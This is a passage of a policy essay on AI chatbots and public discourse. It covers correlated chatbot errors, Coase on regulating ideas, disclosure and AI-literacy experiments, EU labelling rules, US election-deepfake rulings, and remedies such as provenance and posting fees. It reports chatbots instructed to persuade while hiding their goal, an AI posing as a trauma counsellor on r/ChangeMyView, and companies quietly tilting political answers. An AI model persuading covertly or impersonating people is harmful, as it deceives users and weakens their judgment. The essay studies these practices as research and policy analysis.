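When a few firms dominate an ordinary market, economists worry mainly about high prices. In the market for advice, this kind of imperfect competition can also lead many people to make the same mistake at once. Suppose a thousand people ask the same chatbot when voter registration closes, and it gives last year's date. They will agree with one another and may all miss the deadline. If they had asked a thousand different neighbours, some would have got the wrong date, but they would probably have heard a different one from somebody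 else.

Rival chatbots can expose each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose two chatbots each misjudge 10 of 100 claims. If their errors are unrelated, on average they will both be wrong about only one claim and will disagree about 18. A user who consults both and looks into the disagreements could catch nearly all the mistakes. If they misjudge the same 10 claims, they will never disagree, so consulting the second will make the user more confident without revealing any mistakes.

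Actual chatbots fall in between. *@Grok Is This True?* found that when Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI search tool, both rated a post on X, they agreed 52.6% of the time and gave opposite verdicts 13.6% of the time. A user who asked both would get a fair number of warnings that an answer might be wrong. But their agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because both may have relied on the same bad source. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Competition between companies doesn't fix that, since their models search the same web.

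Competition is more likely to correct faults that come from one company's choices, such as a political slant, a refusal to discuss a subject or a habit of guessing, but only if somebody compares the answers. People who asked Grok to check posts were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) predicts that AI companies seeking profits will increasingly cater to one side or the other. People would then have several advisers to choose from but still hear only one, like the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of slanted newspapers.

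Fact-checking can become concentrated even in a system designed to be open. Anyone can apply to run an AI writer for Community Notes, but SpaceXAI's own writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. It uses versions of Grok, the chatbot that people on X also ask to check posts. If Grok is wrong about a claim, the same error could appear in its reply and in a proposed note, and readers could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

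The human raters are an important safeguard, particularly against notes that favour one side. SpaceXAI has also published the writer's code, and the notes and ratings are public, so outsiders can look for repeated errors. But raters can reject only errors they recognise. The writer is designed to favour notes that people of different political views will find helpful, which helps filter out partisan distortion but does much less to prevent mistakes that both sides find plausible.

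## Remedies that act on speakers and remedies that act on listeners

A regulator checks fever medicines for shoppers who can't judge them, but no regulator checks a chatbot's answer about tariffs for voters who can't judge it. In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), the economist Ronald Coase asked why Western countries treat goods and ideas so differently. People who favour regulating goods usually say that consumers know too little to choose well, that producers can't be trusted, and that officials are competent and mean well. When the subject is ideas, the same people tend to trust consumers and producers and distrust officials.

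Coase doubted that the public is any better at judging economic policies than at judging food. He wrote that newspapers and politicians make many false statements, yet nobody would take seriously a Federal Press Commission modelled on the agency that polices false advertising. People who spread a harmful proposal also don't compensate those it hurts. He concluded that, by the standards economists apply to goods, the case for government intervention is stronger for ideas.

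Coase blamed the double standard on intellectuals, who trade in ideas and would rather regulate other people's business. American newspapers, for example, defended press freedom fiercely but rarely objected to government regulation of broadcasters. British newspapers helped stop the early BBC from broadcasting news before seven in the evening. But Coase acknowledged that a doctrine can be sound even if the people who promote it benefit from it.

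Coase wanted governments to weigh the same considerations in every market. He wasn't calling for censorship, and the same considerations might still lead to different rules for soap and books. By his argument, anyone who thinks officials are too incompetent to regulate newspapers should want them to regulate less of everything else. People who trust officials to regulate medicines should likewise explain why they can't be trusted to regulate news.

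The main reply is that governments have a special interest in controlling criticism of themselves. Newspapers can expose an official's mistake in setting a standard for soap, but an official who regulates newspapers can suppress the reporting needed to correct her mistakes. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, gives recent examples from an American administration that had promised to end censorship. The administration barred the Associated Press from press events for refusing to use its preferred place names, and began deportation proceedings against lawful immigrants over things they had said online.

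Coase could accept this reply, because it is a reason to worry more about officials' motives in one market than in another. The reply is also weaker against rules that don't require officials to judge whether a political claim is true.

### Who tends the garden

Sparrow and Goodin suggest replacing the market metaphor with a garden, in which ideas take root and spread or wither. The soil is the society's culture, history and material circumstances, and a true idea may fail in soil that doesn't suit it. It may also fail because people already believe so many falsehoods that it sounds implausible. "Weeds" are worthless ideas that keep better ones from growing.

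A good gardener mostly leaves the plants alone, but sometimes prepares the soil, shelters a seedling or contains an invader. Sparrow and Goodin compare this work to funding science, running road-safety campaigns and outlawing the denial of truths that a society considers fundamental. They add in a note that containment is especially appropriate when hundreds of a new species blow in at once. They had in mind minority cultures meeting a dominant one, but the description also fits a sudden influx of machine-written text.

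Sparrow and Goodin admit that the garden metaphor leaves open who the gardener is and who decides which ideas are weeds, but they think it better to face those questions than to trust a market to answer them. A government that suppresses harmful ideas will be tempted to start with those of its critics. But it can improve the conditions for debate without choosing among ideas, for instance by teaching people how chatbots persuade or by making campaigns say who they are. These remedies avoid much of the objection to official control, so it matters a great deal whether they work.

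### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Governments most often propose telling people that they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared that with telling people what the AI is for. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a model arguing for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts without revealing that goal. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label plus the model's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its purpose.

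Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, by 13.1 points among those who saw the label, and by only 6.3 points among those who had read the instructions. The label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label thought they remembered one.

People who had read the campaign's instructions argued back more and considered its methods less acceptable. The study required them to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, but real voters might close the chat as soon as they saw such a notice. The notice is accurate only if the campaign reports its instructions honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

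A warning can also work without the campaign's help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a literacy lesson that was a single short paragraph. The lesson explained that language models make unintentional mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political topics with a model that usually argued against their initial view.

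The warnings cut the change in people's opinions by about 48% (with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. The warnings also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole, which suggests that a brief warning need not make people suspicious of every chatbot.

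These experiments are consistent with each other if people resist persuasion once they realise that a chatbot may have an agenda, but don't realise this just from knowing it is a chatbot. Even then, they are only partly protected. Kalla's open conversation and the pre-election chats with Trump and Harris supporters changed opinions even though people knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### Discernment or mere resistance

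A warning can also make people less likely to accept true claims. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources linked to the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT, which had been instructed to be truthful, then argued for the economists' view.

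The strongest warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Of the people who saw it, 22% completely gave up their misconception, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. The warned participants wrote more and argued harder, much as people in the other experiments did when they resisted a campaign's chatbot. A note that models can have biases, without saying whom they favoured, reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness significantly less.

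None of the three experiments shows whether warnings make people more discerning. Two used political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and the third tested only arguments for the expert view. If a chatbot normally moves people 12 points toward a claim, whether it is true or false, a warning that cuts both effects to 6 points makes people harder to persuade but no better at telling truth from falsehood. A warning that cut the effect to 10 points for true claims and 3 for false ones would make them more discerning. Researchers could test this by adding warnings to half the conversations in an experiment like the one in which AI argued for and against conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand say researchers should look for ways to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

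Greater resistance can still be reasonable. A listener who learns that a chatbot was instructed to argue for one side should expect it to omit contrary evidence, and should give its case less weight even if every fact in it is correct. By Blocher's standard, she then has better grounds for what she ends up believing. But if she is falsely told that an honest chatbot secretly serves the other party, she has worse grounds for rejecting what it tells her. A warning is therefore most likely to help if it is accurate, and a politician can use an inaccurate one to keep supporters from accepting corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that politicians in both American parties already question the neutrality of AI.

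These remedies address imperfect information about the speaker, but they also burden legitimate persuasion. A health agency that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to disclose that purpose, and the chatbot might lose half its persuasive effect. If every campaign made the same disclosure and lost the same proportion of its effect, opposing chatbots would stay evenly matched. Accurate claims would gain no advantage over false ones, but chatbots would lose some influence relative to ads and other forms of persuasion.

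### Europe's labels

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to AI. FEDIL's *AI Act update* describes an exception where this is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video. A separate duty covers deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

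The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force a few days earlier, delayed only some of these duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The law firm Reed Smith says nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before August. A code of practice describes how to label content, but DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* notes that the underlying duties apply even to organisations that don't sign it.

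The British experiment suggests that the chatbot rule will do little to reduce persuasion, at least in conversations where people already know they are talking to a machine. Labels could still be useful elsewhere. Members of r/ChangeMyView did not know that an AI had invented the trauma counsellor they were arguing with, so a label would have told them something important. But people who run such accounts have the strongest reason to leave the label off.

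Honest users will bear most of the burden. Someone who uses AI to write about politics in a second language may worry that a label will lead readers to dismiss the argument. In the British experiment, the label did not meaningfully change how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was. This burden may therefore be light, though readers of an essay might react differently.

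Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's separate rules on political advertising are a better model. Those rules require advertisers to identify political ads, name the sponsors, and explain the logic of any targeting that uses personal data. They don't cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require a campaign's chatbot to state who is paying for it and what the campaign wants it to achieve. That would give voters information they lack without requiring an official to rule on the campaign's claims.

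### American bans on election deepfakes

Several American states have gone further and restricted deceptive media around elections. Hawaii's law prohibited people from distributing election advertising with realistic fakes of someone's speech or conduct between February of an election year and the general election, if they recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. Violators could face criminal charges. Distributors could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, which on an image had to be at least as large as the largest text.

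The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts political humour, challenged the law, and a judge of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently blocked it on 30 January 2026 (*Babylon Bee v. Lopez*). The judge applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but the law was so broad that the state's lawyer conceded it could apply to a private message that only one person saw.

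The case depended largely on whether Hawaii had less restrictive options. The state's expert said that deepfakes are realistic, memorable and spread too fast for counter-speech to catch up. The challengers' expert replied that written misinformation has the same features, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread. The judge considered counter-speech a viable alternative. The state's expert agreed that teaching people to recognise fakes could help, but said it would take more resources than a ban. The judge answered that a state can't restrict speech just because a ban takes fewer resources.

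The state had to prove that its ban was necessary, so the judge didn't need to find that counter-speech would undo all the damage. Coase compared the market for goods with the market for ideas, and the burden of proof differs between them. Uncertainty about harm counts against a drug company, which usually has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. It counts in favour of a political speaker, because an American government has to justify restricting a political message before it can enforce the restriction.

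The ruling also illustrates the worry about self-interested officials. Hawaii's law covered both flattering and hostile fakes, but it allowed candidates to sue, and the judge noted that no candidate would sue over a fake that helped them win. A law that looks neutral could therefore be used mainly against critics.

In Montana, a political group mailed voters doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags. A 2025 state law restricts deepfakes in the 60 days before voting but exempts satire, and some of the politicians filed complaints. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* that the state's election regulator dismissed the complaints on 20 August 2026 because the pictures were outlandish enough to count as satire. The dismissal was reassuring for the group, but its right to speak had depended on an official recognizing the pictures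 as satire.

A federal judge ruled the following month that the law probably violates the First Amendment. Her preliminary order protected the ads that the group and its organiser planned to use in the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The law's definition of a deepfake refers to an intent to injure a candidate's reputation, so the law is easier to use against ads that attack a candidate than against ads that praise one.

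A California law would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that a judge struck it down in August 2025. A platform that has to act on users' complaints may remove doubtful posts to be safe, and rival campaigns have a strong incentive to complain about each other's posts.

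Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains in force because a federal appeals court refused in February to suspend it. The court did not find the law constitutional, but refused because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Moreno's *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the court also held that a political commentator had no standing to sue because he hadn't shown that the law threatened him enough. The trial judge in the case threw out an expert statement defending the law because it contained fabricated, AI-generated citations, according to the challengers' lawyers in HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison*. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, is challenging the law separately.

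### Both sides of the First Amendment argument

Opponents of these laws argue that speech does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, as the Supreme Court said in 2012 when it struck down the law against lying about military medals. Defamation and fraud are exceptions, but they typically require actual harm, whereas Hawaii's law required only a risk of it. Satirists also object that a fake labeled in huge letters is no longer funny. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, calls the Hawaii ruling an important victory for satire over an overly broad law.

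Supporters can reply that voters gain nothing from a convincing recording of something a candidate never said. A satirist can make the same point with an obvious cartoon, while a realistic fake may deceive people who never see the correction. Some readers have mistaken the Babylon Bee's own articles for real news. But a law strict enough to prevent every such misunderstanding would also prevent a lot of political humour.

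Mei agrees with the opponents about current law but thinks the law has gone wrong. She argues that AI-generated content is protected despite its harms, and that courts will probably reject most attempts to control how platforms moderate content. She says the Supreme Court used to protect the free circulation of information, but since the 1970s has increasingly protected the editorial choices of whoever controls a channel. She fears that free speech is becoming a "generalized veto on governance", and wants courts to rebuild the doctrine around democratic participation. Her own examples of officials punishing critics are a reason to be careful about how much power that would give the government.

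In the deepfake cases, people had chosen to use AI to express something, so it was fairly easy to see whose speech was at stake. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify because perhaps nobody chose its words. It has a weak claim to protection if we protect speech so that speakers can express themselves, but who or what produced it matters much less if we protect speech so that listeners can hear arguments and judge for themselves. The marketplace of ideas is mainly an argument about listeners, so its supporters can't easily exclude AI just because it isn't human.

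Treating a chatbot's answers as its owner's editorial choices would make it harder for a government to order the company to repeat official views. It would also make it harder to stop the company from quietly tilting its political answers, which users can't easily detect. Requiring companies to disclose deliberate persuasion would be less intrusive than controlling the answers, but in the United States the requirement might still fail in court, because the Hawaii ruling treats compelled disclaimers on political speech as restrictions that must also survive strict scrutiny.

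Narrow bans are easier to defend. Hawaii prohibits knowingly publishing false information about when, where or how to vote. Officials know the correct information, voters who are misled can lose their vote, and hardly any legitimate argument depends on giving the wrong date. Such a law could cover a chatbot's message as well as a leaflet. It wouldn't address misleading forecasts about tariffs, but a ban on those would require an official to decide which forecast was right.

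### Proving where something came from

Proof of origin addresses a different problem, people's difficulty in telling a genuine recording from a fabricated one. A camera could attach a digital signature that lets software detect whether anyone has altered the recording. That would make it harder for a mayor to dismiss a real recording of a bribe as fake. The marks that the EU requires instead identify synthetic material. They can't show that unmarked material is genuine, because someone may have removed the mark or used a system that never added one. Proof of origin also can't show whether a claim is true, because a genuine clip can mislead by leaving out the next sentence and an AI-drawn chart can be accurate.

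Coase saw both sides of this problem in newspapers' use of anonymous sources. Readers struggle to judge how far to trust a story when they don't know its source, but some people won't speak honestly if others can identify them. Someone who films police abuse may want to prove that the video is real without revealing who filmed it. A good system would let people prove that a file is unaltered without publishing their names, and wouldn't treat every unsigned video as a fake.

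Proof of personhood, which means showing that a real and distinct human controls an account, addresses fake agreement. If each person could have only one verified account, someone who wanted 10,000 accounts to pose as worried neighbours would have to recruit 10,000 people. Paying them $5 each would cost $50,000, whereas inventing them with AI costs almost nothing. The system wouldn't stop real people from posting what a chatbot wrote, and poor people might rent out their accounts. It would also burden people who lack identity documents and those who need anonymity. Whoever issued the credentials could silence people by revoking them, so this remedy too needs someone trustworthy in charge.

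### Putting a price back on posting

Charging for posts would address mass production directly. At one cent each, a million posts a day would cost $10,000, while someone who posted 20 times would pay 20 cents. The charge would matter most where distribution is otherwise free. It would add little to the costs of a campaign that already spends $5 to get one person's attention.

A daily limit on posts would favour the rich less than a charge would. But if the limit were 50 posts, an operator could publish a million a day by opening 20,000 accounts, so the limit would need some proof of personhood to work. It would also need exceptions for legitimate automated accounts, such as those that send flood warnings.

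Charging a fee can also restore some of the information that a letter to a legislator used to carry. In the fishing ban example, once an app made writing easy, only about 2% of the letters came from people who cared about the ban. If a $1 fee cut the share who write from 20% to 15% among those people and from 10% to 0.5% among everyone else, about 23% of the letters would come from people who cared. But the fee would also stop a quarter of the writers who cared, probably the poorest ones.
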